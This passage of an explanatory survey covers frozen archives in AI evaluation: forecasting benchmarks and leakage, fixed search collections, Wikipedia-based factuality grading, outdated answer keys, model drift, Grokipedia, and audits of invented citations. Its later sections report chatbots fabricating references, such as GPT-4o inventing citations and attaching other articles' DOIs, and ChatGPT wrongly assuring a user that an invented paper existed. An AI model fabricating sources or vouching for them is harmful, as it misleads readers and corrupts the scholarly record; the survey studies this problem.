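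*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition, which has 1,417 questions from October 2025 whose outcomes were known by December, with about 10,100 stored pages for each question. Agents, which are models that choose their own searches and which pages to read, worked entirely offline. One built on Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score of the four compared, at 0.131, and one built on GPT-5.4 scored 0.151. When Opus had to work from research summaries prepared by another system, its score worsened to 0.153, so doing its own searching improved its forecasts. A live test could not easily have shown this, because researchers can't rerun it under the same conditions. FutureSearch reported a best score of 0.116 for the summer of 2026 on a third edition with 2,386 questions, but that edition added numerical questions,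 so the scores aren't directly comparable.

The stored pages date from well after ChatGPT's release, so some are surely AI-written. That hardly matters here, because a forecaster in October 2025 would have read the same pages.

The main drawback of searching only an archive is that an agent can't find what nobody collected. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) therefore combines two sources. Half of each list of search results comes from an archive of 20.1 million news pages that Common Crawl captured before 1 July 2026, together with old versions of Wikipedia articles. The other half comes from the live web, after a language model has checked each page for later information. The model withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages, including some legitimate ones whose date was unclear. The researchers rechecked 3,087 pages more thoroughly and found 14 that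 had passed despite apparently revealing later information.

Unlike their checker, the filter in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) is given the question and its outcome, which can lead it to remove the wrong pages. In one case it withheld a forecast of award nominations published two days before the announcement, apparently because the forecast was right. A filter like this could make a test too hard by removing the best forecasts along with the leaks.

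*OWE-Bench* (2026) offers a useful check of whether a frozen search tool works. A model forecast 150 questions from the betting site Polymarket. With search results from a stored snapshot, it did about as well as the market price on the day of the question. When the tool filtered only by publication date, the model beat the market by 0.052 in Brier score. Such a large improvement from weaker filtering is a strong sign that later information leaked into the search results.

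### Fixed collections for search agents

Researchers also freeze search collections for tests unrelated to forecasting. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 obscure factual questions that agents answer by searching the web. The live web changes, and each agent may use a different search engine, so a better score may not mean a better model.

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the live web with a fixed collection of documents. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it find pages that supported the answer. It failed for 124 questions, and missing pages ruled out another 137. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 and approved 830. The researchers added misleading pages from related Google searches, for a total of 100,195 documents. Using the same documents, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with a simple keyword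 search and 70.1% with a search tool that matches by meaning, so the 14-point difference came from the search tool.

The researchers picked every document for one of the questions, so the collection is much smaller and more relevant than the web. *Projecting BrowseComp-Plus onto ClimbMix* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) therefore found evidence for the questions in a web collection of 553 million documents that wasn't built for the test. *CORE* (2026), a study of search agents, uses both collections and a Wikipedia snapshot from 1 November 2023. Fixing the documents makes results repeatable, but it confines an agent to a past date only if every document predates that date.

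### What a frozen copy can't keep out

A search engine can leak later information through the order of its results, even if every page is old. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that a Google search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, returned results about US politics, including an article on how the Electoral College works. The date became widely associated with US politics only after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 likewise prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology.

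*Bench to the Future* has this weakness because it uses live Google results to rank its stored pages. *OWE-Bench* found that its snapshot slightly favoured research papers and software that became prominent after the cutoff, about as much as live search did. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem in their archive by ranking pages only by the words they contain, using word statistics from before the cutoff. This probably finds fewer useful pages than a modern search engine would. *ForecastGym* (2026) saves search results while each question is still open and replays them later, so the ranking also dates from that time, but researchers have to plan the collection in advance.

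No archive can remove what a model learned in training. Liptay and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, seemed to use information from after October 2025 in its forecasts. A frozen collection is therefore useful as a forecasting test for only a short time. Once new models have been trained on the outcomes, researchers need new questions and newer pages.

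The choice of questions can also give away the outcome. Someone in 2021 could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so only a "no" could have been confirmed by then. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one collection had been settled early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for similar reasons. Researchers can avoid this by using only questions for which they could have confirmed any possible answer by the time of the test.

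## Can a frozen snapshot serve as the answer key for facts?

Researchers also use frozen collections to grade the factual accuracy of what a model writes. They usually use Wikipedia, because it covers many subjects and anyone can download a dated copy. The resulting score measures how well the model's text agrees with that day's Wikipedia, which is not always correct.

### Marking an answer claim by claim

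The method comes from work on automated fact-checking. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had people write short claims based on the introductions of popular articles in the June 2017 Wikipedia dump. The writers then altered many of the claims, for example by negating them or swapping one name for another. Other people labelled each of the 185,445 claims as supported, refuted or "not enough info". The third label covered claims such as "Shakira is Canadian". Wikipedia described her as Colombian, but that did not refute the claim because a person can have two nationalities.

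Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied the idea to text that language models write. Their automatic version works in five steps:

1. A model writes a biography of someone who has a Wikipedia article.
2. Another model splits the biography into short statements with one piece of information each.
3. For each statement, a search program retrieves five passages from the person's article, as it stood on 1 April 2023.
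4. A language model reads the passages and marks the statement as supported or not.
5. The score is the number of supported statements divided by the number of all statements, averaged over the biographies. Refusals to answer don't count.

In one example, a chatbot wrote that Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on 25 November 2023, but Wikipedia gave the date as November 2020. Splitting the sentence into separate claims lets the grader accept the citizenship and reject the date.

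Min and colleagues define the score as agreement with a chosen source and assume that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a version built from open models, keeps that assumption. Wikipedia's biographies mostly satisfy it, but the article on the Australian politician Tim Fischer gave two different years for the start of his term as ambassador to the Holy See, so either year could count as supported.

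Only the older of these two dumps is a pre-generative archive. The one from April 2023 dates from four months after ChatGPT's release.

### Fixed sources and live search

Many current tests check claims against the live web. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes three, SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact, which split a long answer into claims and search for evidence on each. Live search covers far more than a single encyclopedia, including recent facts. But search results change, which is also a problem in tests of search agents.

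To avoid this, *IUQ* (2026) replaced Google Search with Wikipedia articles when it checked answers to 50 prompts from an existing test. *SciHazard* (2026) still searches the web, with a date limit of 15 April 2026. Date limits let some later information through, as the forecasting studies found, but *SciHazard* saves and publishes every result so that later runs use identical evidence.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of source. One part of the test has 2,104 questions that models must answer from memory, all with answers supported by Wikipedia. Another has 1,884 questions with fixed answers, but models can search the live web through the search engine Brave. A third tests whether a model's response stays within a document it is given. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in December 2025, scored 76.4% on the memory questions and 83.8% with search. Claude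 Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% and 73.2%. These gaps don't measure exactly how much search helps, because the two parts use different questions.

| Test | What the marker compares answers with | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| *FEVER* | Wikipedia, June 2017 | Yes |
| *FActScore* | Wikipedia, 1 April 2023 | Yes |
| FACTS, memory questions | Stored answers with support in Wikipedia | Yes |
| FACTS, search questions | Stored answers, though models search the live web | In part |
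| SAFE, VeriScore, FaStFact | Live search results | No |
| *SciHazard* | Saved search results | Yes, once saved |

A frozen snapshot also keeps out a model's own mistakes. If a chatbot invents a detail about a minor politician and someone copies it into Wikipedia, today's article will seem to confirm the detail, but the August 2022 dump won't contain it. Live search carries the same risk on a larger scale, because any page it finds may be AI-written.

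Even with a frozen source, other parts of the test can change. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same answers in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. The model that marks the answers can also change. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), GPT-4o was the evaluator in an experiment on AI agents. Eight runs in May 2026 showed a strong effect, and eight identical runs in June showed none, although both sets used the same dated model name. The only plausible cause the researchers could think of was an unannounced update. Anyone running a test that has to stay comparable for years should therefore use an open model as the marker and keep a copy of it.

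### True claims that the snapshot lacks

Amatya and colleagues measured how much a fact-check misses when it relies on a narrow source. They tested five methods of training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to make fewer factual errors, and checked the same biographies against web search and against the person's article in a 2023 Wikipedia dump. Before this training, web search supported an average of 35.1% of the model's claims, and the Wikipedia articles supported 14.0%. The articles supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search supported, and few others.

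The ranking also changed. Two of the training methods scored below the untrained model when the biographies were checked by web search and above it when they were checked against the dump, one of them by a statistically significant margin. A researcher could have reached opposite conclusions from the same biographies, depending on the source.

The dump's age probably explains little of this gap. The check used only one article per person and matched short passages by keyword, so it would have missed facts on other pages and some that the article worded differently. A wider search of the same dump would probably have narrowed the gap.

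Min and colleagues had found a smaller problem. They searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported statements about little-known people and found that three were true. One was about a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which Google Books listed but Wikipedia did not mention. In the newer study, the web supported roughly three in ten of the claims that the dump did not. Thirty statements are too few for a precise estimate, so the two results may differ less than they seem to.

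A live search also rejects true claims. Two of the researchers in the newer study checked a sample of VeriScore's verdicts by hand. On the claims where their own judgments matched, they agreed with 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections.

When an article doesn't mention a claim, how strongly that suggests the claim is false depends on what articles of that kind normally include. A chatbot named *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's films, but Wikipedia's pages on the actress and on the film did not mention each other. That is fairly good evidence of an error, because such pages usually list films and casts. Another answer said the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity, which his page did not mention. That is very weak evidence of an error, because articles often leave out donations.

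Tests with three labels separate claims the evidence contradicts from claims it does not settle. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked a sample. For subjects with a Wikipedia article, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, contradicted 1.2%, and did not settle the other 30.5%. A test with two labels would have reported nearly 32% as unsupported, and many readers would have taken all of those claims for errors.

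The system began with one subject and followed the links in its own articles to others. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), which presents the project's website, reports that as the subjects became more obscure, the supported share fell from 94.0% to 56.0%, while the contradicted share stayed below 2%. The paper concludes that the model was not making more false claims about obscure subjects. The figures don't establish that, because an invented detail about an obscure person is unlikely to conflict with any source. Such details would count as unverifiable, so their number could have risen greatly without changing the contradicted share.

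### Errors and outdated answers in the key

Besides hoaxes like the coati's invented name, Wikipedia contains claims that its sources don't support. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) examined articles on notable people, which biography tests rely on. About 20% of the claims in the opening sections had no support in the rest of the article. About 27% of the claims they checked in the main text had no support in the publicly accessible sources cited. Most of these claims may still be true, since an editor can write something correct and cite the wrong page. But a dump preserves any that are false, and a test that uses it as the answer key will mark a model's correct answers wrong on those claims.

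Answer keys written for a test contain mistakes too. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) produced *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 questions, because OpenAI's original SimpleQA had wrong answers, repeated questions and a skewed choice of topics.

Other answers are right at first but go out of date. The SelfAware test, released in 2023, gives China as the most populous country, so a model that answers India is marked wrong. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for outdated answers in five popular tests. They selected the questions whose answers can change and compared the stored answers with what a search program found on 18 and 19 July 2025. The last column is the product of their two figures.

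| Test | Questions whose answers can change | Outdated answers among those | Outdated answers among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

These figures are probably too high. When people checked 105 of the search program's answers, about a tenth were wrong, and most wrong answers would look like a change in the facts. The BoolQ result is especially doubtful because its questions have yes-or-no answers, so even random answers would disagree with the key only about half the time.

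Jiang and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the current answer but lost the point because the key was old. For GPT-4o mini, this happened on 17% to 24% of the changeable questions, depending on the test. On Natural Questions the figure was 24.1%, almost the same as the share of outdated answers. The program comparing the answers was probably inconsistent, sometimes treating different wordings of one fact as different facts. Otherwise, these figures would mean that the model had the current answer to nearly every question whose answer had changed, but to only 17% of the others. The study is good evidence that answer keys go out of date, but not of the exact rate.

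Old reference text can also influence a model's answers. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B's answers agreed with current facts more often than with the answer key, by 2.7 percentage points. When the model was given the passages, its answers agreed with the key more often, by 12.2 points.

Careful wording avoids much of the problem. "Who was the US president in 1995?" will have the same answer in 2040. *The FACTS Leaderboard* requires its memory questions to be about fixed facts or to include a date, and people rejected search questions whose answers seemed likely to change within five years. Some questions could still go out of date, such as a memory question that asks for the boxer Cristian Mijares's record. The stored answer of 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws will stay correct only if he never fights again.

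Another solution is to ask the model for both an answer and the date when it applied. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) tested this on questions from Wikipedia. Accuracy fell by an average of 21.7% when the date also had to be right, which means many correct answers came with wrong dates.

### Four reasons for a mismatch

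When a model's answer differs from a snapshot, the cause may lie in the world, the record, the model or the wording.

| What changed | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The world | The August 2022 dump names Boris Johnson as prime minister, and the model names a successor | Find dated sources showing that each answer was right in its time |
| The record | The dump has a wrong birth year, which an editor later corrected | Read the article's edit history and find a source independent of Wikipedia |
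| The model | The dump and today's article agree, but a new version of the model usually gives another answer | Put the question to both versions many times |
| The wording | The key says 206 °C and the model answers 479 K | Compare the meanings by hand, or with a looser marking rule |

When a model's answer doesn't match the frozen snapshot, comparing that snapshot with a newer one can often help explain why. If the 2022 and 2026 dumps contain the same answer, the mismatch probably isn't due to a change in the world or a later correction. If the dumps differ, the edit history usually shows whether an editor was updating a fact or fixing a mistake.

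Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with answers from a 2022 dump. An older model gets 900 right, or 90%. Its successor gets 860 right, or 86%, all among the 900 that the older model got right. Of the 40 lost answers, 30 concern facts that have changed since 2022. If the successor's answers to those 30 are correct today, at most 10 of the lost answers are regressions, a decline of one percentage point instead of four. Some of the 10 may be corrections to the record or differences in wording. The 30 need checking as well, because a model can replace an outdated answer with a false one.

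The old key can even rank the two models in the wrong order. Suppose 50 of the questions concern facts that have changed, and the older model gave the 2022 answer to all of them. The successor gives the current answer to 30 and the 2022 answer to 20. By today's facts, the older model has 850 right answers and the successor has 870, but the frozen key shows a fall of four percentage points.

Both totals are valid. The first measures agreement with the record of 2022, which a historian might want, and the second measures how useful the model is today.

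### Putting the same questions to successive versions

Questions with permanent answers make changes in the model easier to see. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether certain numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. Prime numbers don't change, so the cause had to be the model or the way it answered. Accuracy fell partly because the June version was less likely to work through a problem step by step when prompted to. GPT-3.5 improved greatly on the same questions over the same period. *ChatLog* (2023) began recording ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 tests every month and every day, which helps to date a change.

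Models' answers also vary without any update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that in Chen, Zaharia and Zou's study, a single version gave inconsistent answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. At 7.0%, an unchanged model would change 70 of its answers to 1,000 questions, more than the 40 lost answers in the example.

The solution is to ask each question many times. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. When they randomly shuffled the answers between versions, they almost never found a change by this rule.

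| Upgrade | Test | Change in score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
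| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

A change in the total therefore shows only the net effect of gains and losses. A drop from 900 right answers to 860 could come from 40 losses, or from 100 losses and 60 gains, and only comparing individual questions shows which.

The last row clearly shows a change in wording. When Xu and Wu marked the same responses again with a looser rule that ignored surface formatting, the drop shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04. The newer model followed the substance of the instructions about as well as the older one, but missed the exact format more often. That is a fault when a program has to read the output, but it doesn't measure the model's grasp of facts.

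Developers retire old model versions, after which nobody can ask them new questions. Xu and Wu published every response they collected, so later researchers can regrade them with a better answer key.

A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Some names point to whichever version is current. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed in two months. Even a name that the developer documents as fixed may not guarantee consistent behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a Claude 4.6 model in June and August 2026. Anthropic states that it does not update the weights or configuration behind such a name, but one bias had halved by August, while a related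 one was unchanged. The model also used extended reasoning in 59% of the June runs and all of the August runs. The paper attributes the change to the software that runs the model, and recommends recording the date of every test along with the model's name.

### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched the encyclopedia Grokipedia on 27 October 2025. xAI's model, Grok, writes and revises the articles, and readers can only suggest corrections. Musk presented it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers politically biased. Checking Grokipedia against Wikipedia resembles checking a model against a snapshot, except that both are encyclopedias and both keep changing.

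Much of Grokipedia began as Wikipedia articles. *What did Elon change?* (2025) covers the launch version, which had 885,279 entries. Of the articles the researchers collected, 56% were adapted from English Wikipedia under its free licence, and these were on average 90% similar to the originals. Later versions seem to rely less on Wikipedia's text, according to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025).

Where Grokipedia copied Wikipedia, their agreement is no better as evidence than the newspapers' agreement about the coati's name. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) found only a weak correlation, 0.18, between the two sites in the kinds of contributors who edited the same pages. But the data came from shortly after Grokipedia began allowing edits, and even if the contributors differ, a copied sentence is not independent evidence.

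Grokipedia's articles are much longer than Wikipedia's and cite twice as many sources. They rely more on academic, government and user-generated material, while Wikipedia relies more on news sites. Articles that Grokipedia had not adapted under the licence were 3.2 times as likely as their Wikipedia counterparts to cite at least one source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, and 13 times as likely to cite one the editors have blacklisted.

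These ratios make Grokipedia look worse than they should, for two reasons. An article with twice as many citations has more chances to include a bad one, and the ratings come from the editors of the rival encyclopedia, who presumably avoid sources they have rated badly. The study partly addresses both problems by also measuring the share of citations in each reliability category, which doesn't grow with an article's length, and by using a separate set of reliability scores. Grokipedia still had a lower share of reliable sources and a higher share of unreliable ones. This is reasonable evidence of weaker sourcing, but a poor source can be right about a particular fact.

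Saeed and Razniewski took the 1,000 most edited Wikipedia articles that also exist on Grokipedia and had GPT-5 mini write its own versions from memory. They then checked claims from the GPT-5 mini and Grokipedia versions against Wikipedia and 133 selected websites. The GPT-5 mini versions scored as more factual than Grokipedia's, though they were only about half as similar to Wikipedia's wording. This counts against the idea that staying close to Wikipedia's text guarantees accuracy. But the researchers were testing their own system, a small model judged the claims, and any true statement Grokipedia had added would have counted as unverified if their sources lacked it.

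If Wikipedia is the answer key, every difference counts against Grokipedia, even where Grokipedia has corrected a mistake. The comparison can establish which passages Grokipedia copied, what it added or left out, and where the two conflict. A dated dump helps identify copying, because a sentence that was already in Wikipedia in August 2022 cannot have come from Grokipedia, though both could have taken it from an older text. Finding out which of two conflicting statements is true requires a source independent of both encyclopedias, such as a newspaper report from the time.

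## Can catalogues and library holdings expose invented sources?

Chatbots sometimes cite sources that don't exist. Publishers, libraries and databases list most published works, so confirming that a source exists is usually quick, but showing that one doesn't exist is much harder.

### Checking a reference step by step

A full check has five steps:

1. Split the reference into authors, title, year, journal, volume and pages.
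2. Look up its identifier. Most recent papers have a DOI, a permanent number that leads to the publisher's page for the paper.
3. Search for the title and authors in databases of research papers, such as PubMed, OpenAlex and Crossref, where publishers register DOIs.
4. Search library catalogues, and look up the stated volume and pages.
5. Open the source and find the passage that should support the claim.

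A working DOI is weak evidence that a source exists unless it leads to the cited paper. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* found that GPT-4o invented 35 of the 176 citations it produced in an experiment. It supplied DOIs for 33 of the invented citations, and 21 of those DOIs were valid but belonged to unrelated articles.

A title search has to tolerate small differences. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, score the similarity of two titles as

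1 − (single-character changes needed to turn one into the other / length of the longer title)

and accept a match at 0.9 or above. One wrong letter in a title of 50 characters gives 0.98. But authors also shorten titles from memory. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, mention a reference to "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID". The real title spells out "intellectual disabilities" and runs to 114 characters, 68 more than the short version, so the two score at most 0.40. A person can see that they are probably the same paper.

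Checking the cited volume and pages can provide stronger evidence than a failed database search. If a different article is on those pages, the reference is wrong, even if the databases are incomplete. Printed library volumes are especially useful for this check because their contents are hard to change unnoticed.

### Invented works, wrong details and misused sources

A reference that fails one of these steps may still lead to a real work. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* describes an editorial that credited two researchers with papers they had never written. The editorial also cited real articles but gave the wrong authors. A reader could find the real articles by title, but not the two invented papers.

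Some cases are hard to classify. Guillaume Cabanac, who studies fabricated papers, did not recognise a work that a dental journal had cited as his. Naddaf and Quill, in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report that its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. A language model may have garbled the title, but people and other software do this too. Veerbeek (2026), in *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles*, found references with the right authors, journal and pages but a very different title. Several researchers who had cited them traced the problem to technical faults, such as errors in their reference management software.

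A reference can also be correct in every detail but cite a source that doesn't support the claim, and checking this requires reading the source. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider this problem more common than invented works and say that reliable ways to detect it are still being developed.

### How many published papers cite inventions?

Topaz and colleagues checked 2.47 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Their program compared each of the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number with the record under that number. A language model screened out mismatches caused only by formatting. The program then searched for the remaining mismatched references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and found no trace of 4,046 of them, which appeared in 2,810 papers. When three reviewers examined a sample of 500 entries,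 the program's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 may be real works.

The true number of invented references is probably much higher, because the audit skipped the 23% of references without a PubMed number. Topaz and colleagues describe these as mostly websites, books and reports, but any invented paper without a number would have been skipped too.

Zhao and colleagues used papers from before ChatGPT as a control sample. They looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, first in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, then in Google Scholar. Until late 2022, a small and fairly stable share failed to match, mostly because of formatting problems or works missing from the databases. The researchers attribute the rise since then to language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in the biomedical archive PubMed Central, 0.39%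 on the preprint server arXiv, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences and law. If the trend continued to December, the four collections they studied would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

This estimate, like those from excess vocabulary, depends on an assumption about what would have happened without AI. If authors had started citing more works that databases don't cover, some of the excess references would be real. But the excess was larger in papers and fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing, which supports the researchers' explanation.

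Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in three years. Much of the gap is probably due to references that Topaz and colleagues skipped. They also counted a reference as invented only if every search for it failed, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated a total without deciding which references were false.

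Other audits cover narrower groups of papers. Sakai and colleagues examined papers from three major language-processing conferences, and Veerbeek checked work by researchers at Dutch universities. *When Citations Lead Nowhere* (Han, Manoharan and colleagues) covers papers on AI in education and related subjects, and *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) covers papers from four conferences on AI and computer security.

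| Audit | Papers checked | What counts | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 2.47 million, biomedical | Title in none of four databases | 0.22% in 2025, 0.36% in early 2026 |
| Veerbeek | 136,471, Dutch universities | Neither title nor journal details lead to the work, confirmed by hand | 0.18% since 2023, 0.5% most recently |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842, language processing | No such work, or at least two key details wrong, confirmed by hand | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
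| Han and colleagues | Over 3,200, AI in education | A reference that the researchers could not verify | 2.16%, 2023–2025 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Conference papers, AI and security | At least two references with no such work or largely wrong authors | About 5% at two of the conferences in 2025 |

The studies' figures differ partly because they define invented references differently. Russinovich and colleagues count a real title with entirely wrong authors as invented, while Topaz and colleagues do not. Veerbeek's figure is low partly because he hand-checked only papers with at least two untraceable references. He also accepted any DOI that existed without comparing it with the rest of the reference, so he would have accepted the 21 invented references to which GPT-4o attached another article's DOI.

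Peer review seems to remove few of these references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints with their published versions and found that 85.3% of the apparently invented references were still there. Corrections after publication are even rarer. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

### Why a missing record is weak evidence

Suppose that 2% of 1,000 references are inventions, and that a catalogue lacks 5% of real works. The search fails for all 20 inventions, but also for 49 of the 980 real works. Only 20 of the 69 unmatched references, or 29%, are false. The result depends heavily on how complete the catalogue is:

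| Share of real works the catalogue lacks | Real works unmatched | Inventions unmatched | Inventions among the unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 20 | 95% |
| 1% | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| 5% | 49 | 20 | 29% |
| 40% | 392 | 20 | 5% |

The first row might describe articles in journals that PubMed indexes in full, and the last might describe pamphlets from a region whose libraries have put little online.

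In actual audits, the share of suspicious references that proved to be invented has been even lower than 29%. Veerbeek examined by hand the references that searches of four databases and the web had failed to find, and fewer than one in ten were invented. The rest included works from before the internet, reports that no journal had published, translated titles, articles still awaiting publication and book chapters behind paywalls. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, confirmed 30 of 464 suspicious references, or 6.5%, as inventions.

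Searching a second catalogue helps only if it covers different works. If its gaps were unrelated to those of the first, it would lack two or three of the 49 real works missing from the first, and 89% of the references missing from both would be invented. But obscure works tend to be missing everywhere. If the second catalogue lacked half of the 49, only 45% of the references missing from both would be invented. Databases also copy from one another. The librarian Tay notes in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that OpenAlex for a long time indexed only works that it could match to a Crossref record, so it was little help with works missing from Crossref.

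Several unmatched references in one paper are more suspicious than the same number spread over many papers. Sakai and colleagues found at least one invented reference in 5% of the papers with one unmatched reference, and in 61% of those with four. If every unmatched reference were equally likely to be invented, only about 20% of the papers with four would have contained an invented one. They therefore suggest checking any paper with three or four more closely. That is sensible for their conferences, because they searched only for references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's main venues, and nearly all of those works should be online. The same threshold would not suit a history of a provincial Ottoman court, which could easily have forty unmatched references and no invented ones.

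### How live indexes absorb inventions

An invented work can also turn up in a search. Tay explains that when Google Scholar finds a reference that matches none of its documents, it may create an entry from the reference alone, labelled "[CITATION]". These entries are useful for real works that are not online, but an invented work can also get one, which then collects citations like any other entry. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not appear to create such entries.

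Sakai and colleagues traced an invented reference in a 2025 conference paper, which cited "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly published in 2024 at a leading conference on language processing. No such paper exists, but Google Scholar had an entry for it, and at least one other paper had cited it. The 2025 paper's authors may have copied the reference in good faith, so an invented reference doesn't prove that whoever cited it had used a chatbot.

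The education researcher Ben Williamson found another invented source while editing a journal. A manuscript cited a 2021 article by him, "Education governance and datafication", which he had never written. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes finding the same title online with a co-author, a different journal and the year 2022. Tay examined an invented paper attributed to the same two authors and counted 43 citations to it in Google Scholar. When he asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it answered that the paper existed and pointed to a web page that only cited it.

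Some of the papers citing that work are dated 2019 and 2021, so Tay suspects that human error may have started it. He also warns that the papers are poor and their dates may be wrong. The versions Williamson found are dated 2021 and 2022, which makes a genuine citation from 2019 doubtful. A web capture of one of the citing papers, made before ChatGPT's release, would settle whether a chatbot could have been responsible.

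Repeated citations are poor evidence that a source exists, even when the citing authors haven't copied each other. *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, an analysis featured by Digital Humanities Now, argues that models combine real authors, journals and keywords in predictable ways. Two authors using chatbots could therefore receive the same invented citation independently.

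Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that they could not link to any real publication. Their own method accepts a reference if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited the same title, so it misses an invented reference once enough papers have cited it. Topaz and colleagues would also not have counted an invented reference that had a Google Scholar entry.

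### What a frozen catalogue adds

A catalogue from before 2022 can't contain entries based on later citations. If a chatbot cites a book from 1998, librarians had 23 years to add it to a 2021 catalogue. If the book is missing from that catalogue but appears in an index today, either someone catalogued a real book late or the index lists a book that doesn't exist.

Suppose that all 1,000 references in the earlier example are to works dated before 2021, and that 8 of the 20 inventions now have entries in a live index. A live search leaves 12 inventions and 49 real works unmatched, and misses the other 8 inventions. A snapshot from 2021 leaves all 20 inventions unmatched, along with perhaps 60 real works, because cataloguers have added 11 real works since. The snapshot alone therefore gives a longer list to check, but comparing it with the live index shows 19 references that are only in the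 live index, 8 of them inventions. The auditor can check where each of these new records came from. A copy in a library is good evidence that a book exists, but an entry built only from other papers' references is not.

The audits by Topaz, Zhao, Sakai and Veerbeek all used databases from after ChatGPT's release, so they don't show how many more invented sources a frozen catalogue would catch. A frozen catalogue also can't be used to check works dated after its snapshot. The invented paper on attack prompts is dated 2024, so its absence from a 2021 catalogue isn't evidence that it was invented.

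Frozen records can also help expose false dates. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports 1,655 papers on Zenodo, a public repository that gives every upload a real DOI. The papers were attributed to two journals that do not exist, with publication dates from 2020 to 2023. The most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, a name that Claude models often gave to fictional experts. The registry's timestamps show that 99% of the DOIs date from March and April 2026. Someone who checked only that the DOI worked could accept one of these as a paper from 2021. A list of DOIs saved at the end of 2023 would contain hardly any of them, although in this case the registry's timestamps are enough to reveal the false dates. Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the papers by May 2026.

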